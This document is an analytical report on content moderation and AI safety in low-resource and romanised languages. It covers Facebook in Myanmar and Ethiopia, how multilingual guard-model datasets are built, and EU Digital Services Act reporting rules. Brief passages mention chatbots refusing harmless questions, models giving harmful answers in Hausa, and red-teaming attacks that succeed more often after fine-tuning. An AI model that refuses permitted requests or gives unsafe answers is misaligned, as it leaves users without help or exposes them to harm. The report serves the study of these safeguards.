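Tests show how a safeguard treats text researchers chose, but only records of systems in use can show whether people were harmed. Some of the most detailed records concern Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia. In both countries, people used Facebook to spread hatred of a minority while the company had few staff and little software that could read the local languages. The language gap was not the only reason posts stayed up, and some would probably have remained even if the company had covered every language.

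### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017, Myanmar's army committed atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The next year Facebook (now Meta) commissioned BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess Facebook's role in the country. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) draws on interviews with Facebook staff and consultations with about 60 people, including activists, officials and aid organisations. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not audit Facebook's records or measure how well its moderation worked, so the assessment gives no error rates.

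Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were adequate but badly enforced. They wanted the company to hire Burmese staff who knew the country's politics and conflicts. In 2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin, according to the press investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. A second started in early 2015. Reviewers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but none of them spoke Burmese, and one recalled having to say so when a possible case of hate speech came up. Facebook had 60 Burmese-language reviewers by August 2018 and 99 by November, about one for every 200,000 users in the country.

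Burmese is one of more than 100 languages in Myanmar. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* reports that a Facebook spokesperson said the company could review other "dialects" too, but that local technology specialists doubted it. A journalist for WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* asked whether any reviewers were proficient in Myanmar's other languages. A spokeswoman replied only that when a user reported a post in one of them, Facebook consulted people who knew the language. This arrangement does nothing about a threat in Shan, for example, unless someone reports it.

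Even posts in Burmese were hard to process because of how phones stored the text. Most software uses Unicode, a standard that gives each character a fixed code. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) reports that over 90% of phones in Myanmar used another system, Zawgyi, and could not properly display help pages written in Unicode. The mixture of systems made it harder for software to detect harmful posts and for users to report them. The problem resembles the one with romanised Bangla, where a classifier trained on one written form failed on another. But a Burmese sentence can look the same in both systems, so someone reading a post might not notice why the software had missed it.

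#### Facebook's reply and its figures

In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), the company's reply to BSR's assessment, Facebook product policy manager Alex Warofka agreed that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. News outlets treated the assessment as an admission of guilt. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, suggests that this impression came partly from Warofka's note and calls the assessment itself "anodyne". BSR's findings are indeed milder in places. For instance, BSR concluded that Facebook was linked to the risks of hate speech and incitement only through its users, and did not cause or contribute to them through its own actions.

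Warofka also gave figures to show that detection was improving. Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar for hate speech in the third quarter of 2018. It found 63% of them before users reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

These percentages cover only the content that Facebook acted on, so they don't show how much hate speech it missed. If users had posted 80,000 hateful items that quarter and all 64,000 decisions were correct, Facebook would have missed a fifth of them. If users had posted 640,000, it would have missed nine-tenths, but the published figure would still be 63%. The figure could also rise because users had stopped reporting posts, which they might do if earlier reports got no response.

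#### Causes other than language

More Burmese-speaking reviewers would not have solved every problem. Facebook normally made false information less prominent instead of deleting it. In July 2018, it changed its rules to remove more falsehoods that could contribute to violence. Before then, a reviewer who fully understood a dangerous rumour may have had no rule that allowed them to remove it.

The army also spread its messages through pages that looked like independent news sites. Facebook removed 52 pages in August 2018 and banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. A company has to investigate who runs the accounts, as well as read the posts, to detect such a network. BSR also mentions discriminatory beliefs, weak legal protection and many users' inexperience with the internet. It says the relationship between Facebook posts and offline violence is not fully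 understood.

### Meta and the war in northern Ethiopia

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and forces loyal to the government of its Tigray region. By one estimate, up to 600,000 civilians died over the next two years. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) examines Meta's part in the abuse of Tigrayans, an ethnic group from the north. Amnesty interviewed six affected people and conducted nine interviews with experts, journalists and content moderators. It also used the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Amnesty is an interested party in a lawsuit against Meta in Kenya, and one of the people suing works for Amnesty, so it is not a neutral observer.

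The report's title comes from the son of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at a university in Bahir Dar. In October 2021, a Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers published the professor's photograph and accused him of abuses. A second post named his neighbourhood and alleged that he had helped in a massacre. Commenters called for violence against him. His son repeatedly reported the posts to Facebook, but attackers killed the professor outside his home on 3 November. The son believes his father would be alive if Facebook had acted on the reports. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because Tigrayans in the region already faced arrest and violence.

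#### Which languages Meta could moderate

Ethiopia has 85 languages. Meta told Amnesty in September 2023 that it could review posts in four of them: Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. These are the most widely spoken, so the share of the population covered is much larger than the share of languages. Coverage was thinner during the war, when about 25 moderators in Nairobi handled Ethiopian posts in only three languages, Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo.

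Automated detection was even weaker. In 2020, Meta had no classifier for hate speech in Ethiopia, and its automatic removal system could not read the local typeface. Meta also acknowledged in internal documents that year that language barriers stopped users from reporting posts. By 2021, it had listed Amharic and Oromo among the languages for which it wanted to expand automated systems, but the war had already been going on for months. In an internal assessment that year, Meta rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and its own ability to respond to inciting content as zero out of three. This assessment is strong evidence of neglect because it comes from the company itself.

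Having moderators who knew the language was not enough either. During the war, "junta" and an Amharic phrase meaning "daytime hyena" became insults for Tigrayans in general. A former moderator told Amnesty that he and his colleagues passed new terms up through several layers of staff, and that a reply could take months. An insult could spread widely in that time.

Coverage in the rest of Africa was also limited. Foxglove's *2nd Petitioners Supporting Affidavit* (2022), from the Kenyan lawsuit, describes the Nairobi centre as moderating Facebook posts from most countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It lists ten languages: English, Swahili, Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Zulu, Tswana, Afrikaans, Somali and Hausa. Yoruba and Igbo are missing, although Meta may have moderated them elsewhere.

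#### Meta's reply and other causes

Meta told Amnesty it had invested more in automated detection in Ethiopia in 2021 and hired more Ethiopians to work on moderation. When Amnesty sent its allegations, Meta replied that it fundamentally disagreed with them but could not comment further because of the lawsuit. By October 2023, Amnesty had found no sign that Meta had carried out the independent assessment of its role in Ethiopia that the company's appeals body had recommended. Without that assessment, outsiders can't tell how many threatening posts users reported, how many Meta removed, or how long removal took.

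Amnesty blames Meta's business model more than its language coverage. Facebook's ranking system favoured posts that drew comments and other reactions, and Amnesty argues that this spread inflammatory posts to more people. It therefore concludes that Meta contributed to the abuses, a stronger finding than BSR's about Myanmar. Amnesty had reached the same conclusion about Myanmar in 2022, partly because of the ranking system.

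Some posts also stayed up for reasons unrelated to whether Meta understood them. In July 2021, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" on Facebook. The post was still there in October 2023, with over 8,000 shares, even though newspapers and a United Nations adviser had drawn attention to such language. Meta almost certainly understood the post. The company had previously said that it did not want to judge what politicians may say, though it also accepted that some posts were too dangerous to leave up.

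*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* concludes that the people most exposed in both countries were those whose languages Facebook's systems served least. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because people are often attacked in a language other than their own. Much of the abuse of Tigrayans used Amharic terms, and Amharic was one of the three Ethiopian languages that had moderators. A company that wants to protect Tigrayans therefore needs good moderation in Amharic as well as Tigrinya. Moderation in Tigrinya matters especially when Tigrayans report a threat, appeal against a removal or face abuse in their own language.

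### Users of four low-resource languages

Myanmar and Ethiopia are extreme cases. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied more ordinary experiences of moderation in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Their 18-month project covered Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili in Kenya and Tanzania, Tamil in India and Sri Lanka, and Quechua in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed users, moderators, activists and company staff.

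Users of all four languages complained of hate speech and harassment that platforms handled inconsistently. Many also worried that platforms would remove harmless posts, particularly speakers of Tamil and Quechua, who more often believed companies wanted to silence them. Some Quechua speakers chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often did not moderate it. This gave them more freedom to speak, but it would also leave them less protected from abuse in Quechua.

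The survey is useful for finding problems but not for estimating how common they are. It covered frequent users, who have more posts that could be removed and see more abuse than occasional users. It also recorded what respondents believed had happened, and nobody checked the removed posts against the platforms' rules.

#### Removals and reports in the Maghreb

The study of Maghrebi Arabic shows how difficult it is to identify the cause of a removal. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, surveyed 111 users, conducted 14 interviews and held five focus groups. Of the 110 people who answered the question, 40.9% said that a platform had removed or restricted something they had posted. They could choose more than one reason:

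| Perceived reason for the removal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Political reasons | 25 |
| The platform is biased against us | 17 |
| To silence my opinion | 15 |
| I broke the rules | 8 |
| The platform doesn't understand my language | 7 |
| Other | 3 |

Elswah reports that 82 people answered this question, but 40.9% of 110 is 45. Whichever number is right, few users blamed language. They may have misjudged the cause, since a filter can remove a political post because it misread a dialect word, and the user would see only that a political post was gone. Still, the results don't support treating every wrongful removal in Maghrebi Arabic as a language error.

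Most participants said that censorship had been heaviest during the war in Gaza. A Moroccan creator's Instagram stories usually had about 20,000 viewers, but barely 1,000 when they mentioned Palestine. Many participants suspected shadowbanning, in which a platform makes posts harder to find without telling the user. A TikTok moderator confirmed that staff there could mark a video as "hard to find", but this does not prove that Instagram used something similar on the Moroccan creator's stories. Less interest from followers could explain part of the drop, though probably not all of it.

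There is better evidence that dialects cause difficulties for moderators. Companies assign them posts from any Arab country, and some words mean different things in different countries. *Qar'a*, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. A Moroccan moderator could easily misread an Iraqi joke or miss an Iraqi insult. Elswah did not measure how often this happens. A researcher could measure it by giving the same posts to moderators from the writer's country and from elsewhere and comparing their decisions.

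About three-quarters of the people surveyed had reported a post as abusive, and about half of them were dissatisfied with the platform's response. Some users had organised mass reporting campaigns to get harassing accounts removed. The same tactic can get an account removed when it has broken no rules, so a wrongful removal may start with a campaign by other users rather than with a filter.

Some users also disguise words they expect a filter to catch. If developers train filters to treat unusual spellings or digits inside words as signs of evasion, the filters may flag ordinary Arabizi. Elswah's study doesn't test this, but researchers could do so with a paired test.

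#### Depending on local organisations

Users in the Maghreb often turned to civil society organisations, which passed their complaints to the companies, but a reply could still take months. People in Myanmar described a similar arrangement, and one told BSR that Facebook seemed to have outsourced the job to local groups that lacked the resources for it. In Ethiopia, Meta had a "Trusted Partner" programme for such groups, but a member of one group said the company was extremely slow to react.

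This arrangement probably leaves smaller language communities worst off. A Tunisian organisation with a contact at Meta can draw attention to a threat in Tunisian Arabic, but a community without such an organisation may have no one to forward its complaints. Researchers are also less likely to hear about its problems.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, takes a different approach and gives moderators posts in their native language. Elswah and colleagues report that its users were largely satisfied, but the researchers question whether the method would work on a much larger platform.

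#### A removal that depended on a translation

Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. In a case from Myanmar, Facebook removed a Burmese post as hate speech because it contained a phrase that the company had translated as a profane insult to Chinese people. All four reviewers who examined the post found that it broke the rules. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, and said the post was meant to help stop the military regime. The Board overturned the removal because the post as a whole criticised the Chinese state, not Chinese people.

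The Burmese word can refer to the country or to its people, so a fixed translation could not show which one the user meant. The four reviewers' agreement did not guard against error, because they all applied the same rule to the same phrase. One case can't show how common such mistakes are, especially since the Board hears only a small selection of appeals. But it does show that hiring more reviewers can't prevent all wrongful removals. Reviewers also need instructions that allow for more than one meaning and time to read the whole post.

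### Chatbots and private conversations

All of these records come from social platforms, where other people can see at least some of what goes wrong. Meareg Amare's son could find the posts about his father, and Amnesty could later describe them. A chatbot's answer is normally visible only to the person who asked. Someone who wanted harmful help and got it has no reason to complain, and someone who got a dangerous answer by accident may not recognise the danger. If a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user may ask again in English. A lack of complaints in Tigrinya is therefore very weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for people who write in that language.

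The company that runs the chatbot is in a better position to find out. If it can protect users' privacy, it could have native speakers label a random sample of conversations in each language, then publish how often the chatbot gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests. Unlike Facebook's figures for Myanmar, these rates would include failures that nobody reported.

The results would also have to show each script separately. About 82% of the Hindi WhatsApp messages that Khullar and colleagues examined were in Latin letters. Suppose a chatbot for the same users gave harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests in Devanagari and 10% of those in Latin letters. A company that tested only Devanagari would report 2%, but the overall rate would be about 8.6% if harmful requests were split between the scripts in the same way as the messages.

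## Shortages of data and the people who supply it

Native speakers could assess how safe a chatbot is in Tigrinya or romanised Hindi by labelling real conversations, but few safety datasets in such varieties exist, and few people are able to make them. Developers usually translate English data instead, which seems to work tolerably for languages such as Polish and Korean but does little for Hinglish or Arabizi, because translation programs rarely produce them.

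### Which languages researchers study

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, even though Chinese has plenty of data. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language, so a reader could easily mistake their results for facts about language models in general. The survey covers only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it probably misses some work on hate speech and abuse.

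Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, looked more closely at 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. The datasets in those papers cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. The table uses an existing six-level scale of how much data a language has:

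| Data available in the language | Datasets with at least one such language |
|---|---|
| Plenty of text and labelled data | 89.7% |
| Plenty of text, little labelled data | 69.2% |
| Some text, too little labelled data | 48.7% |
| A small but growing number of labelled datasets | 28.2% |
| Very little data of any kind | 20.5% |
| Almost no digital text | 7.7% |

The last figure seems to be three datasets out of 39. Even these percentages overstate coverage, because a dataset counts towards a level if it includes just one language at that level. But Krasnodębska and colleagues set out to exclude papers about only one language (though ten of their datasets cover just one), so they have probably missed some work by researchers for their own communities.

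A systematic review from August 2026, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, concentrates on the languages with least data. Its team searched three databases of research papers and found about 1,500 records, or 1,300 without duplicates. A keyword filter cut these to 242. Claude Sonnet then read the title and abstract of each and kept 70, and the researchers chose 50 of those by hand. They also checked the papers that Claude had rejected and found none that they needed. English still dominates in the 50 studies, and each low-resource language appears in only a few. For African languages, the review found just three test sets, one of which deals mainly with truthfulness. (AfriGuard came out two months later.)

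Neither review helps much with mixed or romanised writing. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted all variants of a language as one because many papers don't identify the variant tested. The August review's search terms include code-switching but not romanisation or transliteration, and the team considered only papers written in English, so a study of Arabizi published in French or Arabic would be missed.

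### How developers make safety data

To build a guard model, developers define the harms it should catch, write or collect prompts, label them, check the results and train the model. Each step is harder in a mixed or romanised variety.

The definitions normally come from a written policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists nine categories, from violence to copyright. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues started from an English test and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, then added to them after talking to two experts on AI governance in Africa. Local advice matters because people writing examples can't apply a general rule against dangerous advice to a danger they don't know about. The August review cites a study in which an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people.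 Policies also differ so much that researchers can't easily combine small datasets. Krasnodębska and colleagues found anywhere from one to 44 categories of harm, often with different names for the same thing.

For the prompts, the Qwen team collected examples for each category and had language models write more, using lists of relevant keywords. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, so that the guard model wouldn't treat an ordinary verb such as "make" as a warning sign. Romanised Nepali has about six spellings per word, and a keyword list would have to include all of them. A model that always chose the same spelling would produce text more regular than what people type. Real messages would be better, but many are in private chats, like the WhatsApp messages from Indian mothers that Khullar and colleagues examined. A 2018 dataset of hate speech in mixed Hindi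 and English was the first of its kind, according to its creators, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes such datasets as still scarce.

Labelling takes people who can read the variety, know the local politics and are willing to read abuse. Even in languages with plenty of speakers online, labellers often disagree about what is harmful. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 50 items in 16 languages. Agreement averaged 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

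Developers therefore often leave most of the labelling to models. The Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on each item, and the labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled set. An overall score could hide poor labels in small languages. In TukaBench, for instance, GPT-4.1's labels were much less reliable in Amharic than in Swahili.

The checks can also work against mixed writing. The Qwen team tested its translations partly by looking for text that mixed languages. This is sensible if the aim is standard Thai or Arabic, but the same check would probably discard a good Hinglish sentence as a faulty translation.

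The balance of safe and unsafe examples in training data affects what a guard model blocks. In early experiments, the Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a guard model let more borderline messages through. A developer with hundreds of thousands of examples can adjust this balance. But if the only available data in romanised Bangla is a collection of hateful comments, a guard model trained on it might treat romanised Bangla itself as a sign of hate and block customers' complaints.

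### Why developers translate English data

Translation is quick and cheap, and developers can reuse the original labels because a harmful English prompt normally stays harmful in Italian. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the AI company Cohere, discusses why developers use translated data despite its known faults. The Qwen team says it used translation because safety datasets in other languages are scarce.

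#### PolyGuard

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages including English, on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million come from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset that they translated with open models to save money, copying the English labels to the translations. The other 430,000 or so come from real chatbot conversations in many languages, which GPT-4o labelled.

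Kumar and colleagues could afford to have people check only 50 items per language, split between training and test data, so people read about 25 training items in each language out of nearly 90,000. They gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100, and their majority harm labels for the English and translated versions almost always matched (0.94 on the same agreement scale).

The second result is encouraging for translation, at least in these 16 languages, all of which have fairly good translation programs. Together with the 0.46, it suggests that disagreement about what counts as harmful causes more error here than translation does. The result may make the translations look somewhat better than they are, since the same people labelled both versions and would tend to give them the same label. It is also weak evidence about Twi or Wolof.

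The most common harms in the translated data were non-violent crimes and hate, while in the real conversations they were sex crimes and sexual content. A translated dataset therefore keeps the subjects chosen by the compilers of the English data, however good the translation is. Kumar and colleagues report that adding the real conversations made PolyGuard more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of data, including code-mixed text, which is a good reason to collect more of them.

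Even with all this data, PolyGuard works better in English than in other languages. On the MultiJail prompts, its best version had an F1 score of 94 out of 100 in English and 86 in the other languages. On XSafety, another translated set, it scored 72 in English and 35 in the others. Models labelled both sets, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop on XSafety is too large to dismiss.

#### Qwen3Guard

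Qwen3Guard's developers state that it supports 119 languages and dialects. They trained the version that labels whole prompts and answers on 1.19 million examples, divided as follows:

| Language | Share of the training data |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% |
| English | 21.9% |
| Korean | 9.9% |
| Indonesian, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai together | 36.9% |
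| All other languages | about 5% |

If the last 5% were spread evenly over the 106 remaining languages, each would have about 560 examples, compared with more than 260,000 in English. The real distribution is probably less even. The team translated its data into only 15 additional languages, so most of the 119 may have few or no safety examples.

The figure of 119 presumably counts the languages that the underlying Qwen3 model can read. A guard model can apply some of what it learned in Chinese and English to other languages, so the claim has some basis, but a buyer can't infer from it that anyone taught the model what a threat looks like in each language. Hindi is not among the 13 languages listed separately, which may partly explain why Qwen3Guard did so badly on romanised Hindi in the test by Sabadin and colleagues.

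#### When translation is good enough

Krasnodębska and colleagues report that machine-translated tests in low-resource languages often have shifted meanings, bad grammar, and content that makes no sense locally. The August review adds that harms involving several elements often change meaning in translation. It also describes LionGuard 2, a filter built for Singapore and trained partly on Singlish, a local English that borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The filter did better than commercial filters across 17 tests, and adding simple translations to its training data made it worse.

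Other projects in the review had better results with translation. In one on Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another, translating posts into English before classifying them worked better for most low-resource languages than classifying the original text.

Translating messages into English and then filtering them could be the most practical method for a small company, because it requires no safety data in the user's language. It requires a program that translates the variety well. A program that can translate Hindi written in Devanagari may mistranslate romanised Hindi, and if it turns an insult into a polite phrase, the message will pass the English filter. An operator could easily measure this difference by running the same messages through the program in both scripts.

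### What native work requires

Azime and colleagues needed native speakers at nearly every stage of building AfriGuard, even though a model wrote the text. Three people from each country first judged whether the scenarios were realistic and true to local life. Labelling the prompts as safe or unsafe then took roughly 6,000 judgements per language. In a further round, annotators and a language coordinator voted on which type of harm prompts involved. The translations also needed correcting.

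At an assumed two minutes each, the 6,000 judgements alone would take 200 hours per language. That is a lot for a university group that wants to cover ten languages, though not for a company with a billion-dollar budget. Covering romanised forms as well would take more time.

The team chose its ten languages partly by whether qualified annotators were available. This is hard to avoid, but it means that languages with few trained annotators get fewer datasets, which gives their speakers fewer chances to gain annotation experience. AfriHate, a 2025 collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages, also relied on native speakers who knew the regional culture. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that model performance on AfriHate varied greatly between languages, and that the dataset's creators consider local collection and annotation necessary for meaningful measurement.

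*The Multilingual Divide* describes the Aya red-teaming project, which paid annotators in eight languages. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful answers to find a system's weaknesses. The resulting prompts separate harms that people would recognise anywhere from those that depend on local context, a distinction that a translated English list can't provide.

Paying people is not always enough to keep a project going. Cohere's paper reports that multilingual projects lost volunteers to war and power cuts. This risk is greatest in some of the places that most need safety data, because people who could label incitement in a civil war may be living through it.

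The work can also be distressing. A model wrote AfriGuard's harmful prompts, but anyone who labelled a full set would still have read around 1,000 of them.

Social platforms need people with the same skills to work as moderators, and Facebook had few of them for Myanmar and Ethiopia. A filter trained on poor data adds to moderators' work because they have to correct its mistakes.

### Whether money would be enough

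Some of the shortage is due to a lack of money. Kumar and colleagues checked only 50 items per language because they couldn't afford more. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America who have little labelled data or computing power and often have to use unmodified English safety filters.

Modest funding might also achieve a lot, since small guard models trained on Bangla or African-language examples have matched or beaten much larger ones in tests close to their training data. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) trains a guard model on only 1,000 examples, picked at random from 127,600 in existing safety datasets. The August review reports that this model did better than larger classifiers. However, the test prompts in Bengali and Hindi came from Google Translate, and professional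 translators checked only a tenth of them. A developer can therefore teach a guard model to handle translated prompts with little data, but 1,000 examples may not be enough for the way people write in Dhaka or Delhi.

More data can make a model less safe. The August review describes an experiment in which safe models gave harmful answers more often after researchers trained them on harmless text in new languages. Another team trained open models to copy an OpenAI model's refusals in several languages. Attacks then succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often because some of the copied answers were ambiguous. Filtering out those answers made the increase smaller. A funder who pays for a better Hausa model should therefore also pay someone to test its safeguards afterwards.

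Shen and colleagues found that safety examples do little for a language the model barely learned in pretraining. The August review adds that a lack of good tests hides the problem. Ordinary text in the language and better tests would help, but a safety dataset alone probably wouldn't.

Safety data also goes out of date. *The Multilingual Divide* points out that safeguards are hard to keep current as a language changes. A filter trained before the war in Ethiopia, for instance, would not have learned to flag "junta" as an insult to Tigrayans. In romanised writing, new spellings can appear as quickly as new words. It is therefore better to spread a dataset grant over several years, with speakers who can add terms in days rather than months, than to spend it all at once.

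Even when a project has enough money, a community may not want to supply the data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Bird's argument that large multilingual projects often treat a language as an object separate from the people who speak it. On this view, a higher score on a multilingual test is not enough if speakers have no say in what companies build. Some people told Elswah and colleagues that they post in Quechua because platforms rarely moderate it. They might well object to a dataset that made moderation easier, while others who face abuse in Quechua might welcome it. Project organizers could consult both groups before collecting data and let them decide who may use it and for what.

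## What laws and public bodies require

A company may never find out how its filters treat romanised Hindi unless it is required to check. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to publish figures by language on their moderators and on the accuracy of their automated filters. But these figures cover only the EU's 24 official languages, which include Maltese but not Arabic, Hindi or Amharic in any script. The act's broader duty to assess risks can cover any language people use in the EU, but it lets companies decide what to measure.

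### What platforms must publish

The DSA is binding and applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 15, in the text published by the Council of the EU, all but small companies must report on their content moderation at least once a year, including indicators of how accurate their automated filters are and how often they may be wrong. Article 42 also requires "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months how many people they assign to moderation in each official language, what linguistic expertise those people have, and how accurate the automated filters are in each language. Under a similar rule for Burmese, Facebook would have had to disclose in 2014 that it had one reviewer who could read the language.

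The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives platforms a reporting template with entries for languages from Bulgarian to Swedish. Platforms published their first reports in this format in February 2026 and the latest in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

A moderator counts towards a language if they understand it at level B2, the fourth of six levels on a European scale. Someone at this level can follow most standard speech and writing but could easily miss a slang insult. A moderator who knows German, French and English counts in all three languages, though only once in the total. The German figure therefore includes everyone who could review a German post, even if they spend their day on posts in other languages.

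The template has no entry for mixed writing. Platforms assign each item to its predominant language, or to two languages if both contribute equally to the violation. The first two rows below come from the Commission's own example, and the others apply the same rule to invented comments:

| Item | Language under which it counts |
|---|---|
| German video with English subtitles, violation in the speech | German |
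| The same video, violation equally in speech and subtitles | German and English |
| Mostly French comment with a few words of Arabizi | Probably French |
| Comment entirely in Arabizi | None |
| Hinglish comment | English, or none if Hindi predominates |
| Comment in Amharic | None |

A filter's mistakes on French mixed with Arabizi can therefore be counted in the French figures, where nobody could tell them apart from mistakes on ordinary French. Mistakes on comments written entirely in Arabizi would appear only in the platform's overall figures, if at all.

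The Commission asks for precision and recall as well as accuracy, so the figures should reflect both over-flagging and missed harm. To estimate recall, a platform also has to check posts that its filter let through. The template includes a text field where platforms should describe, "where possible", how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories. A company could use this field to report on Arabizi or a regional dialect, but it is not required to.

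### What the reports show

TikTok's latest report covers the first half of 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), the company had 189 million monthly users in the EU and 3,738 moderators, down from 6,354 moderators two years earlier. It removed about 104 million uploads for breaking its rules, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. Because people review so few uploads before removal, the filters' accuracy in each language matters more than it would on a platform where people make most of the decisions.

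Coverage can be thin even in official languages. Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian who also handled Serbian posts, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. TikTok said it covered at least one official language of every member state, which is possible without Maltese or Irish because English is also official in Malta and Ireland. A moderator who reads only English is of little help to a Maltese speaker whose post is removed by mistake.

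*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators for each language with estimates of how much content that language has on six companies' platforms. Smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. The comparison depends on the content estimates, which the researchers had to make themselves. Outsiders can make this kind of comparison when platforms publish staffing figures, but they could not do so for Amharic unless a platform chose to publish its numbers.

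#### How an average can hide a language

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Like Facebook's detection figures for Myanmar, this percentage leaves out the harmful content that the filters missed.

An overall accuracy rate can also hide very poor results in a small language. Suppose 1% of automated removals are in Arabizi and half of those are wrong. If 98.1% of the other removals are correct, the overall rate is still 97.6%. The language breakdown in Article 42 can expose such a problem in Estonian but not in Arabizi.

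#### How reliable the reports are

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the first reports in the new format from eight large social platforms and compares them with 630 million records in a public EU database, where platforms must explain each moderation decision that affects a user. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness.

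Some of the errors are obvious, such as YouTube's report of 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google partly blames privacy protections that make it hard to recognise one person on several devices, although the figure covers only signed-in users. X submitted almost no records to the database for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its records arrived at least a month after the decisions they described. Trujillo and colleagues didn't audit the figures for each language, but a platform that can't give a plausible count of its Dutch users may not have reliable error rates for Dutch posts either.

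Researchers also can't use the database to tell whether a removal was a mistake, because its records give the decision and the grounds for it but don't include the post or a way to find it. To measure how often filters misread Arabizi, they would need the text. They could seek it under the DSA, which lets national regulators approve researchers to receive internal data from very large services. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU or how well companies deal with them. A paired test of moderation in Arabic script and Arabizi could qualify if it addressed such a risk, for instance to freedom of expression.

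### Risks in languages that are not official

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to the rights to free expression and non-discrimination. The assessment must take into account "specific regional or linguistic aspects". The article doesn't limit this to official languages, so an assessment could cover Arabizi in France or Amharic in Sweden. Companies must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, which may include more moderators or better testing.

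This part of the act could do the most for people who write in unofficial or mixed varieties, but it is much vaguer than Article 42. It names no varieties and sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases. A platform could devote one paragraph to "linguistic diversity" and claim to have complied, although independent auditors must check compliance every year and a good one might object. The act also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post, so it doesn't directly require a company to build a hate-speech filter for Amharic.

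Companies publish the results of these assessments up to three months after receiving the auditor's report. They may leave out confidential information or details that could weaken security, but regulators get the full version.

Haj Taleb (2026), in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, notes that platforms must report error rates for Maltese but not for Arabic. Surveys suggest that about 1.1% of EU residents, or around five million people, can speak Arabic, roughly ten times the population of Malta. Haj Taleb proposes an amendment that would add widely used languages, starting with Arabic. Official status is a simple criterion that avoids arguments over which languages to include, but it is a poor guide to where filters fail.

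Users also have a right to complain, whatever the language of the post. All platforms except small ones must handle complaints about their decisions diligently and without discrimination, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the outcome. A platform would struggle to meet this standard for a Tigrinya post if none of its staff could read Tigrinya. The act requires very large services to publish their terms in the official languages of the countries they serve, but not in other languages, so someone who reads only Tigrinya might not be able to find out which rule they had broken.

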